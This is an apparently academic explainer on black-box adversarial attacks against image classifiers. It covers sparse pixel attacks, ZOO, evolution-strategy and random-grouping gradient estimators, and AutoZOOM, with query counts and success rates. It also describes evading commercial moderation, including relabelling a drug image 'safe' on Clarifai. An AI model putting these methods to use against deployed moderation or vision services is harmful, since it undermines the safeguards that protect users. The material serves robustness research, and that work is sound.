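With 10,000 queries and 50 pixels to change, the attack succeeded on 33.5% of ImageNet photographs against a VGG network and 29.0% against a ResNet. With 150 pixels, the rates rose to 58.8% and 49.4%. Targeted attacks failed on every image, even with 150 pixels and 100,000 queries.

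Inaccurate estimates are not the main cause. Croce and colleagues also ran the attack with exact gradients, changing one pixel at a time. At 50 pixels, the VGG network's total error was 42.6% with exact gradients and 49.6% with estimated ones. The black-box version can try up to 1,000 different sets of pixels, which probably explains the higher error. But the targeted attack also failed almost completely with exact gradients, succeeding on 0.4% of images for the VGG network and 1.4% for the ResNet, so a better numerical estimate could not have made it work.

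### Later sparse attacks

Attacks that test full pixel changes instead of using a gradient have done much better. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced CornerSearch, which sets each pixel to each of the eight extreme colours, including black and white, and ranks the results. It then combines changes drawn at random from the top 100, favouring higher-ranked ones. Unlike LocSearchAdv, it applies exactly the changes it has tested.

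On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.56% of images and changed 2.75 pixels on average, compared with 38.4 for LocSearchAdv and 54.5 for white-box JSMA. The LocSearchAdv figure comes from the 2016 paper. Its networks were not available, so Croce and Hein retrained the same architecture to test the other attacks. The 14-fold difference between CornerSearch and LocSearchAdv is too large for retraining to explain. CornerSearch needs eight queries per pixel before it starts combining pixel changes, which is 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 photograph.

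Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS attack skips the ranking. It gives k random pixels random extreme colours, then repeatedly swaps some of them for other random pixels, keeping each swap only if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. With 50 pixels, it fooled the VGG network on 97.6% of images, using a mean of 737 queries and a median of 88. With 150 pixels, it succeeded on every image with a median of 25 queries, and its targeted attacks succeeded on 98.2% of images.

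Blind guesses beat a ranking of the pixels mostly because the blind search rejects bad changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified model in which an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 help the attack, and the attacker may change 20 and needs 10 of the helpful ones. A blind search that keeps every change succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, whereas one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. LocSearchAdv ranks the pixels but keeps every change.

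Newer attacks refine the choice of pixels. According to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Vo and colleagues (2024) use a Bayesian search to decide which pixels to replace with those of a synthetic image, and Song and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning. *GreedyPixel* (2025) treats BruSLeAttack, the attack by Vo and colleagues, as the state of the art and tests against it with up to 20,000 queries and limits of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The GreedyPixel attack is closer to JSMA. It sets pixels one at a time in order of their gradient saliency at the original image and never revises the order. An attacker without the weights must therefore estimate that gradient or take it from a substitute model.

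Sparse-RS is still the black-box attack in sparse-AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness to sparse changes. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced the test, which also includes two gradient-based attacks. On models trained to resist sparse attacks, the gradient-based attacks left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 35% to 61%. On XCiT, an ImageNet model, Sparse-RS was weaker than the better gradient-based attack. With a limit of 50 pixels, it left 40.3% of images correctly classified, compared with 30.5% for the gradient-based attack.

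## ZOO, the Carlini and Wagner attack with estimated gradients

LocSearchAdv and its successors can test whole pixel changes because they alter few pixels. An attack that minimises L2 distortion spreads small changes across the whole image, so it needs the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Carlini and Wagner's white-box L2 attack computes these slopes from the model's weights. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only function values) estimates them with symmetric differences and keeps most of the rest of the attack.

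### The white-box objective

Ideally, the attacker would search directly for the smallest change that makes the classifier output the target class t. Gradient descent can't work with that condition, because a label has no slope: it stays the same until it suddenly flips. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a loss f that is zero or less when t has the top score, and minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where

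f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The difference inside f is the target's deficit, which is how far its logit is below the highest of the others. For the cat photograph with "bus" as the target, the deficit is 3 − 0 = 3. The outer maximum makes f a hinge, which falls with the deficit until it reaches −κ and then stays flat. With κ = 0, f goes flat once the logit for "bus" equals the highest of the others. From then on, only the distortion term has a slope, so the descent starts shrinking the change to the image. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ. At κ = 20, the target's probability must be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the runner-up's before f stops falling. Attackers use such margins when they want the image to fool a second model as well.

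The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the distortion. In the two-pixel model with score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, an attacker starting at (0.60, 0.50) must lower s from 0.20 to zero. Minimising ‖δ‖² + c · max(s, 0) gives δ = −(c/2) · (2, −3) while s stays positive, which lowers s by 6.5c. With c = 0.01, the score stops at 0.135 and the attack fails. It first succeeds at c = 0.0308, with a change of (−0.031, 0.046) and an L2 norm of 0.055, which is the shortest distance to the boundary. A larger c gives the same minimum, because the hinge term is already zero at the boundary and stays zero beyond it.

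Carlini and Wagner found that, on a real network, a large c makes the attack's first steps greedy, following whichever direction lowers f fastest regardless of distortion. On MNIST digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger distortions. Their attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. The distortion with this c was within 5% of the best 70% of the time, and within 30% of the best 98% of the time.

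Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each one as

xᵢ′ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimise over w, which can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image. Simply clipping the pixels after each step works badly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the clipping changes the image behind the optimiser's back.

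To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, which required 200,000 exact gradients per image. Estimating that many gradients with symmetric differences would take 314 million queries for a single 28 by 28 digit, so a black-box version has to use fewer queries.

### Log-probabilities in place of logits

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the probabilities but not the logits. They replace each logit in the loss with the logarithm of the class's probability:

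f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log F(x′)ᵢ − log F(x′)ₜ , −κ )

For an untargeted attack, the difference is the log-probability of the true class minus that of the best other class.

The substitution looks like an approximation but is exact. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log F(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ).

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

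log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ = Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ

Taking log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the leading class doesn't change either, and the two hinges are equal at every image. In the cat photograph, the log-probabilities are −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349, and the deficit of "bus" is again 3. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) derive the same equality in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) points out that the cancelled constant differs from image to image and the attacker can't observe it, so recovering the individual logits, for example to train a copy of the model, is harder. ZOO needs only the differences between logits, but every probability involved must be above zero, and defensively distilled networks often return probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero.

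Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential for attacking well-trained networks, which often give one class nearly all the probability. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.999 and the target 0.0001. The raw gap is 0.9989 and the log gap is 9.21. If a change to the input doubles the target's probability, the raw gap falls only to 0.9987, while the log gap falls to 8.52. The slope with respect to the target's logit is about 0.0002 for the raw gap and 1 for the log gap, so the raw signal is about 5,000 times weaker.

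Rounding can erase a signal this weak. Suppose the target's logit has a slope of 1 at some pixel, and the attack shifts that pixel by 0.0001 in each direction. The raw gap then differs between the two queries by 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. The log gap differs by 0.0002, about 200 times the spacing near 9.

Raw probabilities would be a poor choice even with perfect arithmetic. The raw gap's slope grows from 0.0002 to 0.5 by the time the true class and the target each have a probability near 0.5, so a value of c large enough to start the attack is then 2,500 times too large to finish it carefully. Carlini and Wagner had this problem even with exact gradients. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, a hinge on raw probabilities succeeded 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how they kept the pixels in range, while the hinge on logits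 succeeded every time.

### One coordinate at a time

The second change is that ZOO estimates the gradient numerically, using a symmetric difference with h = 0.0001 for each input value. Including the distortion term in the estimate adds no truncation error, because the symmetric difference gives the exact derivative of a squared distance.

Estimating the full gradient would still take two queries per input value before the image could be updated. Chen and colleagues instead use stochastic coordinate descent, which picks some input values at random, estimates only their slopes, updates those values immediately, and then picks again. One value per iteration is enough in principle, but they use 128 because a graphics processor evaluates images most efficiently in batches. Each iteration therefore takes 256 queries, the same figure that Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) give in *AutoZOOM*.

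To turn a slope g into an update, ZOO uses Adam, an optimiser common in training neural networks. Adam keeps two running averages for each coordinate, one of the slopes and one of their squares:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them for the number of updates T that the coordinate has had, with m̂ = m / (1 − 0.9ᵀ) and v̂ = v / (1 − 0.999ᵀ). The update is

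−η · m̂ / √v̂,

where η is the update size and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. In ZOO each coordinate has its own m, v and T, which change only when the random draw selects it.

On a coordinate's first update, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g. The pixel therefore moves by exactly η, in a direction set by the sign of the slope, as in the fast gradient sign method. Later updates also depend on earlier slopes. If the first slope is 0.5 and the second is −0.1, the second update still moves the pixel in the original direction, by about half of η. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO used an η of 0.01, a hundred times the probe size.

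Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the estimated second derivative to give the step −η · g / f″. Where that estimate is zero or negative, the attack uses −η · g. Estimating the second derivatives requires one extra query per iteration, but they may add little information. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks consist of rectified linear units and max-pooling layers, so their logits are piecewise linear in the pixels. Away from the kinks, the hinge has no curvature, and the true second derivative of the whole objective with respect to a pixel is 2, from the squared distortion. At h = 0.0001, rounding error in the estimate can be many times larger than that.

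In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Adam was usually faster than Newton's method and gave lower distortion. They add on their code page that Adam's advantage depends on tuning its parameters and that Newton's method is more stable close to the optimum.

The tanh substitution also caused a problem for black and white pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. The slope of a pixel x with respect to its w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and zero for a black or white one. Code has to store a white pixel as slightly less than 1, since its w would otherwise be infinite. At x = 0.99999975, for instance, the slope is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a probe of 0.0001 in w moves the pixel by 5 × 10⁻¹¹, about a thousandth of the spacing between 32-bit numbers near 1. Both queries therefore send the same image, and the estimated slope is zero.

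The white-box attack works on the same digits with the same tanh substitution because its exact gradient is tiny but not zero. Adam divides that gradient by its typical size, which restores most of the step, but no rescaling can do this for an estimate of exactly zero. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues dropped tanh and moved any out-of-range pixel back to the nearest limit after each update. They kept tanh for CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to black or white and the attack converged faster with it.

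### Results on small images

Chen and colleagues attacked the same two networks that Carlini and Wagner had attacked. The targeted tests used 100 images from each collection and tried every wrong label for each image, making 900 attacks per collection. The untargeted tests used 200 images. Each attack tried up to nine values of c, starting from 0.01, and stopped early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations. The table gives the success rate, with the average L2 distortion in brackets.

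| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, exact gradients | 100% (1.48) | 100% (2.01) | 100% (0.180) | 100% (0.380) |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% (1.50) | 98.9% (1.99) | 100% (0.200) | 96.8% (0.399) |
| ZOO with Newton's method | 100% (1.52) | 98.9% (2.06) | 100% (0.236) | 97.0% (0.542) |
| Substitute model, white-box L2 attack | 33.3% (3.61) | 26.7% (5.27) | 25.3% (2.97) | 5.3% (5.74) |
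| Substitute model, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

With Adam, ZOO's average distortion is within 1% of the white-box attack's on MNIST and 5% to 11% higher on CIFAR-10. On targeted MNIST attacks it is slightly lower, which two differences could explain. ZOO ran for up to 3,000 iterations per value of c, compared with 1,000 for the white-box attack. Also, if the averages cover only successful attacks, ZOO's excludes the roughly ten cases where it failed, which were probably hard.

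These results are good evidence that the estimated slopes are accurate enough. The objective and the optimiser are nearly the same in both attacks, so a serious error in the slopes would have caused failures or larger changes. ZOO was slower, taking an average of 3.43 minutes per untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.20 minutes for the white-box version.

The substitute-model baselines are weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues trained each substitute on only 150 held-out images, plus synthetic images added over five rounds, and then computed adversarial examples on it. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which helps the baseline, and set κ to 20 for the L2 attack. The fast gradient sign attack could change every pixel by 0.4, far more than ZOO changes most pixels, and still rarely produced the chosen label. The substitute attack queries the real model only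 during training, whereas ZOO queries it throughout every attack, so the comparison doesn't control for the number of queries.

Chen and colleagues report iterations and minutes instead of queries. At 256 queries per iteration, 3,000 iterations on MNIST take 768,000 queries for one value of c and up to 6.9 million for nine values. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 iterations take 256,000 queries for one value and up to 2.3 million for nine.

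Two later papers counted ZOO's queries and got very different results. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the original code on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reported medians of 2.12 million and 2.06 million queries, respectively. Tu and colleagues reported means of 13,000 to 36,000 on MNIST and 10,000 to 26,000 on CIFAR-10, depending on the starting value of c.

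The two papers were probably measuring different things. Nine full runs of 1,000 iterations take 2.3 million queries, only slightly more than either of Alzantot and colleagues' medians, so those medians probably cover the whole search for a small c. Tu and colleagues count queries only up to the first adversarial image. They also reduce the space ZOO searches to a quarter of the dimensions on MNIST and a sixteenth on CIFAR-10, and multiply c by ten after every 100 iterations without a success. The lower figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who just wants a wrong label, but ZOO needs millions of queries to make the change nearly as small as a white-box attacker could.

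### Shrinking the search for large images

Coordinate descent alone is too slow for attacks on Inception-v3. In 1,500 iterations, ZOO updates 192,000 coordinates, fewer than the network's 268,203 input values, which would leave many of them unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore add four techniques for large images.

The first reduces the number of values to search over. The attack optimises a small noise image y of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and enlarges it to 299 by 299 by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values. It then adds the result to the photograph. Writing D for the enlargement, the objective becomes

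‖D(y)‖₂² + c · f(x + D(y)).

The classifier still receives a full-sized image. Each value of y controls a patch a little over nine pixels wide, and 1,500 iterations now update each value about 62 times. However, the attack can no longer add fine-grained noise. Some images may have no adversarial example that uses only smooth changes, and for others the smallest smooth change that works may be much larger than the smallest change of any kind.

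For hard cases, the attack enlarges the search space in stages, which Chen and colleagues call a hierarchical attack. It starts with 32 by 32 noise and moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 (49,152 values) when progress slows. At each move, it resizes the noise found so far to the new grid.

At that size, choosing coordinates uniformly at random wastes queries on corners and background, so the attack uses importance sampling to focus on the object. It divides the image into 8 by 8 regions, finds the largest change it has made so far in each, and samples coordinates with probabilities proportional to those changes, updating the probabilities every few iterations. It doesn't use importance sampling in the 32 by 32 stage, where the space is small enough to explore fully, but it computes the first probabilities from the noise found in that stage.

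Finally, the attack resets Adam's running averages when it finds its first adversarial image. The hinge is then zero, and the attack only needs to reduce distortion. But Chen and colleagues noticed that, without the reset, the optimiser kept raising the target's probability. They attribute this to out-of-date averages. With 49,152 values and 128 updates per iteration, uniform sampling would reach each value only once in 384 iterations, so a running average over a value's last ten slopes would go back nearly 4,000 iterations, to before the label had changed.

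### Results on Inception-v3

Chen and colleagues ran the untargeted test on 150 ImageNet photographs, none smaller than the network's input size. They used only the 32 by 32 space, with an update size of 0.002 and a limit of 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes per image. They fixed c at 10 because searching for it would have required too much computation.

ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images with an average L2 distortion of 1.199, compared with 100% and 0.373 for the white-box attack. No whole number of successes out of 150 gives 88.9%, so the rate probably leaves out a few images that the network had already misclassified. ZOO's limit of 1,500 iterations amounts to 384,000 queries, fewer than the 536,406 that estimating one full gradient would take.

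The distortion was 3.2 times the white-box figure, a far larger gap than on small images. The restriction to smooth noise and the early stop both contribute, and Chen and colleagues expect more iterations to improve both distortion and success. Still, an L2 norm of 1.199 spread evenly over all the input values is a change of about 0.0023 per value, or 0.6 of an 8-bit level. Rounding easily destroys changes that small, which fits the collapse that Bu and colleagues measured when they saved ZOO's images in 8-bit form. Carlini and Wagner deal with rounding by adjusting one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, but a black-box attacker would need a query for each trial.

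Chen and colleagues tested the targeted attack on a single photograph, of a bagel, for which the untargeted attack had failed. Inception-v3 gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0%. They chose "grand piano" as the target, which had a probability of 0.0006%, so the log gap started at about 12. The attack moved to the 64 by 64 space at iteration 2,000 and to 128 by 128 at iteration 10,000. It ran for 20,000 iterations, which took about 260 minutes.

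The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, roughly the number needed to estimate seven full gradients. The complete run took 5.12 million queries and ended with an L2 distortion of 3.425. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacks on the same network had an average L2 distortion of 0.96 for random targets and 2.22 for the least likely targets.

"Grand piano" was the top class with a probability of just over 0.6%, slightly ahead of "bagel". The remaining probability must have been spread over more than 150 other classes, so the network had almost no confidence in any class. With κ = 0, the loss requires only a narrow lead. A service that withholds labels below some minimum probability would not have returned "grand piano".

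Chen and colleagues repeated the bagel attack, removing one technique at a time, to see how much each contributed. The query counts below are converted from their iteration counts.

| Version | First success, iteration | Queries to first success | Final L2 distortion | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.425 | 11.7 |
| No enlargement in stages | none in 20,000 | none in 5.12 million | – | 62.4 |
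| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 4.46 million | 3.635 | 13.2 |
| No Adam reset | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.479 | 12.1 |

The comparison uses only one image, a bagel, which Chen and colleagues chose because the smallest space was not enough for it. The attack succeeded when it enlarged the space in stages and failed when it did not, which they attribute to the size of the space it then had to search. Because they chose a difficult image, the result does not show how many images need the later stages.

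Importance sampling saved about 560,000 queries, or 12.5%, and lowered the distortion by 6%. The attack picks its coordinates at random, so a second run could easily have given a different saving. Resetting Adam reduced the distortion by less than 2%. The versions with and without the reset first succeed at the same iteration. This is expected if both runs made the same random choices, because the reset happens only at the first success.

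Success rates varied widely in targeted attacks on more images. Tu and colleagues ran ZOO on 50 ImageNet photographs with random targets and the same limit of 20,000 iterations. It succeeded on 76% of them, after an average of 2.2 million queries. Alzantot and colleagues ran it on 100 photographs, also with random targets. It succeeded on only 18%, with a median of 2.6 million queries among the successes.

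The treatment of c may explain much of this difference. Tu and colleagues started at 10 and multiplied c by ten after every 1,000 iterations without a success, so on difficult images the attack loss soon far outweighed the distortion term. Alzantot and colleagues followed the original settings, in which c stays at 10. At that value, the optimiser can settle on an image where further progress towards the target would increase the distortion term by more than it reduced the weighted attack loss, as happened with c = 0.01 in the two-pixel model. Neither paper is an independent check, since both share authors with ZOO and use it as the baseline that a new attack has to beat.

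Packaged versions of ZOO may use quite different settings. By default, *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, part of Holistic AI's software toolkit for testing models, uses a probe size of 0.2, 2,000 times the original. It runs 20 iterations for each value of c, with resizing and importance sampling switched off. A model that resists ZOO at those defaults may still fail against the attack that Chen and colleagues tested.

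## Reducing the number of queries

ZOO uses two queries for each input value it measures, and those queries give no information about the other values. With the same two queries, an attacker can shift every input value at once in a random pattern and measure the slope along that pattern. One such measurement gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, but in 2018, attacks that used thousands of these estimates reduced the number of queries needed for a targeted attack on Inception-v3 from millions to roughly ten thousand.

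### Slopes along random directions

Let u be a list of p random numbers, one per input value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker queries x + hu and x − hu and computes

ĝ = [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] / (2h) · u.

The fraction is a single number, the slope of f along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector with one entry per input value, which points in whichever direction, u or −u, increases f. The attacker repeats this for q random directions and averages the results, which takes 2q queries.

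For a linear function with gradient g, the fraction equals g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₚuₚ, whatever the probe size. Entry i of the estimate is that sum multiplied by uᵢ. On average, uᵢ² is 1 and the product of two different entries of u is 0, so the average of entry i is gᵢ and the estimate is unbiased.

The two-pixel model has the gradient (2, −3). To keep the arithmetic simple, let each entry of u be +1 or −1. The slope along (1, 1) is −1, which gives the estimate (−1, −1), with the wrong sign for the first pixel. The slope along (1, −1) is 5, which gives (5, −5). The average of the two estimates is (2, −3), the exact gradient.

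With many pixels and few directions, the errors are much larger than the signal. Each entry contains one useful term, gᵢuᵢ², and p − 1 unwanted ones that cancel only slowly. With normal directions, the squared length of the averaged estimate is (p + q + 1)/q times that of the true gradient, while its component along the true gradient is correct on average. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is therefore about

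√(q / (p + q + 1)) ≈ √(q/p) when q is far below p.

With q = 100, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.02 for Inception-v3's 268,203 input values and 0.18 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If the loss is linear, a step along the estimate raises it about 2% as much as a step of the same L2 length along the true gradient in the first case, and 18% as much in the second.

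If the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next, the sum of many poor estimates is more accurate than a single one, because the components along the gradient accumulate while the errors, which point in unrelated directions, partly cancel. The combined estimate from 100 steps with 100 directions each is then about as accurate as one estimate from 10,000 directions, which for Inception-v3 has a cosine of about 0.19 with the true gradient.

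In a test by Ilyas and colleagues, a one-step attack fooled the classifier on most images with only 20% of the gradient's signs known. If the loss is linear and its slopes are normally distributed, a signed step raises the loss by about as much when the estimated gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the true gradient. Reaching that cosine takes about p/24 random directions, where p is the number of input values. This is 128 directions for a CIFAR-10 image and about 11,200 for Inception-v3.

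### The evolution strategies attack

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* introduced the best-known attack of this kind. It borrows natural evolution strategies (NES), an optimisation method that tries to raise the average of a function over a cloud of random points around x. The gradient of that average is

(1/h) · average of f(x + hu) · u,

so the attacker can estimate it from function values alone. This holds for any function, linear or not, provided the average exists. What the attacker estimates is the gradient of a blurred version of f, and h sets the amount of blur.

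The formula needs only one query per direction, but each query would then contribute the term f(x)u/h. This term averages to zero, but only over many queries, because it is much larger than the slopes being estimated. With f(x) = 0.7 and h = 0.001, its typical size is 700 per input value, whereas the slopes may be around 0.002. The attack therefore draws its directions in opposite pairs, u and −u, so that the term cancels. The result is the symmetric random-direction estimate.

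At each step, the attack queries 50 images, made from 25 random directions and their opposites, with h = 0.001. It then moves every input value by 0.01 according to the sign of its estimated slope, keeping each value within 0.05 of its value in the original image.

The attack was tested on Inception-v3 using 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. With a cap of one million queries, it succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by one-sided differences. The median attack took 231 steps, each based on a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.01 to the true gradient. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, combining all 5,775 directions would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

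According to the paper, its attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. The lower figure is consistent with later tests of ZOO on targeted ImageNet attacks, where the average and median query counts were between 2.2 and 2.6 million. The paper doesn't compare the two attacks directly because they work under different distortion limits. Changing every input value by 0.05 gives an L2 distortion of 25.9, while the distortion of ZOO's bagel image was 3.4. Some of the saving therefore comes from allowing a much larger change to the image.

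Making fewer queries also saved money. At the time, Clarifai charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400 and 11,550 cost under $30.

A variant of the attack works when the service reports only its top class and that class's probability. An attacker who wants a cat photograph labelled "bus" initially sees no score for "bus", so the attack starts from a photograph of a bus. It then moves the image towards the cat in small steps, using NES between steps to raise the probability of "bus", and takes a smaller step whenever "bus" would no longer be reported. This variant succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. The researchers also used it on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that did not add up to 1. Changing each input value by at most 0.1, they made the service label a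 photograph of skiers "dog".

### The choice of random directions

The cosine formula changes little if the entries of u are not normally distributed. If each entry is +1 or −1, as in the older method simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), the p + q + 1 becomes p + q − 1. If the entries are uniform between −1 and 1, the estimate is a third as long on average, which doesn't affect an attack that uses only signs.

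Hayes confirmed this by trying all three distributions in the probe-size experiment. With symmetric differences, all nine combinations of distribution and probe size succeeded on every image, with these median query counts:

| Probe size h | Normal | +1 or −1 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14,815 | 14,586 | 13,719 |
| 0.001 | 17,723 | 17,442 | 18,564 |
| 0.0001 | 20,222 | 19,916 | 19,635 |

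At any one probe size, the number of queries differs by at most 8% between distributions. Shrinking the probe from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the number of queries by 37% to 43%, so the probe size deserves more attention than the distribution. This is especially true with one-sided differences, which fail if the probe is too long. Hayes does not explain the increase. A longer probe may predict the effect of the attack's next step better because it measures the average slope over a distance closer to the length of that step.

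### Fewer values to search over

Since the cosine depends on q/p, an attacker can improve it by reducing p as well as by raising q. Suppose the attack only tries changes from a smaller space with m dimensions, such as the 3,072 values of ZOO's 32 by 32 noise image. Random directions within that space give an estimate whose cosine with the full gradient is about

c · √(q/m),

where c is the cosine between the full gradient and the part of it that lies in the smaller space. With q = 100, m = 3,072 and c = 0.3, the result is 0.054, nearly three times the figure for the full space.

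The smaller space helps only if c is greater than √(m/p), which is 0.107 here. A randomly chosen space would have a c of about that size, so the gain and the loss would cancel. The attacker therefore needs a space that contains more of the gradient than a random one would.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested two ways of measuring fewer slopes. One is random grouping, in which the attacker randomly divides the input values into groups of k, shifts each group up and then down, and assigns the group's average slope to every member. This takes two queries per group. If the slopes within a group are unrelated, groups of eight give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 1/√8, or 0.35, so random grouping is about as accurate as using the same number of random directions. If the slopes are also normally distributed, about 62% of the estimated signs would be correct.

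Another way to reduce the number of queries is to use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a collection of images varies most. The attacker measures the slope of the model's score along only these leading directions. This requires images resembling the training data, and the attacker must assume that the score changes along the same directions as the images.

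The table gives results for untargeted attacks with random grouping, under L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The iterated attacks take 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, and estimate the gradient again at each step.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every slope | 92.9% | 1,568 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
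| One step, groups of eight | 61.5% | 196 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Iterated, every slope | 100% | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 |
| Iterated, groups of eight | 98.4% | 8,000 | 99.0% | 7,680 |
| SPSA | 96.7% | 8,000 | 88.0% | 7,680 |

Grouping substantially lowers the one-step attack's success rate but barely affects the iterated attack's, as expected if poor gradient estimates add up to a useful perturbation over many steps. SPSA uses two queries per step and takes about 4,000 steps. Its lower success rate on CIFAR-10 may be due as much to the settings as to the estimator, since Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA more sensitive to both the probe size and the update size.

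PCA did better than random grouping in one-step attacks but worse in some iterated ones. In iterated targeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks with about 8,000 queries, random grouping succeeded on 97% and 94% of images, compared with 81% and 72% for PCA. This is probably because the PCA attack measures the same 400 directions at every step, so it never uses the rest of the gradient. Random groups change from step to step, and their errors partly average out over ten steps.

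Random grouping succeeded on 20 of 21 images against Clarifai's classifier for indecent images, with around 200 queries per image. In one attack on Clarifai's moderation model, 197 queries changed the label of a picture of a syringe and a white drug from "drug", with a confidence of 1.0, to "safe", with a confidence of 0.67. The sample is small and Bhagoji and colleagues selected the images, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack works on Clarifai's images in general, but the results show that a few hundred queries could be enough on a commercial service.

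Principal components of the gradients would be a more direct choice than those of the images. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, computes them from the gradients of reference models that the attacker can inspect. But no small set of directions seems to contain most of a gradient. Ilyas and colleagues expressed Inception-v3's gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images in terms of single pixels, wavelets and principal components, and no small group of entries accounted for most of the gradient's length in any of these forms. This also rules out an easy gain from compressive sensing, which recovers a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are near zero.

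### AutoZOOM

AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, keeps ZOO's objective and the Adam optimiser but replaces the coordinate estimates with random directions in a smaller space. Its estimator is one-sided:

ĝ = b · [f(x + hu) − f(x)] / h · u,

where u is a random direction of length 1 and b is a scaling factor. Averaging over q directions takes q + 1 queries. Because u now has length 1, the average of ĝ for a linear function is b/p times the true gradient, so only b = p makes the estimate unbiased.

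Tu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at most

4 [ b²/p² + b²/(pq) + (b − p)²/p² ] · ‖∇f‖² + (2 + 1/q) · b²h²M²,

where M limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place. A small h makes the last term negligible. In the bracket, (b − p)²/p² comes from bias and b²/(pq) from randomness. With the unbiased choice, b = p, and a single direction, the bound for Inception-v3 is over a million times the squared length of the gradient. The b that minimises the bracket is pq/(2q + p), or roughly q when q is small. Tu and colleagues therefore set b = q, which lowers the bound to about 4‖∇f‖².

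This guarantee is weak, since an estimate of zero at every pixel would have an error of exactly ‖∇f‖². For a linear function, the exact error at b = q is only slightly below ‖∇f‖². Shrinking the estimate reduces its error without improving its direction. The choice of b should also hardly affect the attack, because Adam divides each slope by its typical size, which cancels any constant factor. The proof also assumes that the gradient is continuous, but the gradient of a network of rectified linear units has jumps.

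The attack uses one random direction per step, which takes two queries, until it finds an adversarial image. It then averages over more directions to reduce the distortion. In tests on ImageNet, using more than four directions brought little further benefit.

The attack searches a space with fewer dimensions than the image, and a decoder turns each point in that space into a full-sized change to the image. The decoder is either ZOO's bilinear enlargement or half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Tu and colleagues train the autoencoder beforehand on unlabelled images, separate from both the target model's training data and the images under attack, so training it takes no queries. They hope a decoder trained on natural images will also produce the object-like patterns that help mislead a classifier.

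The table compares targeted attacks on 50 images per dataset. The initial weight on the attack loss is always 10. All the attacks, including ZOO, search the small spaces, which have 196 dimensions for MNIST, 192 for CIFAR-10 and about 3,072 for ImageNet.

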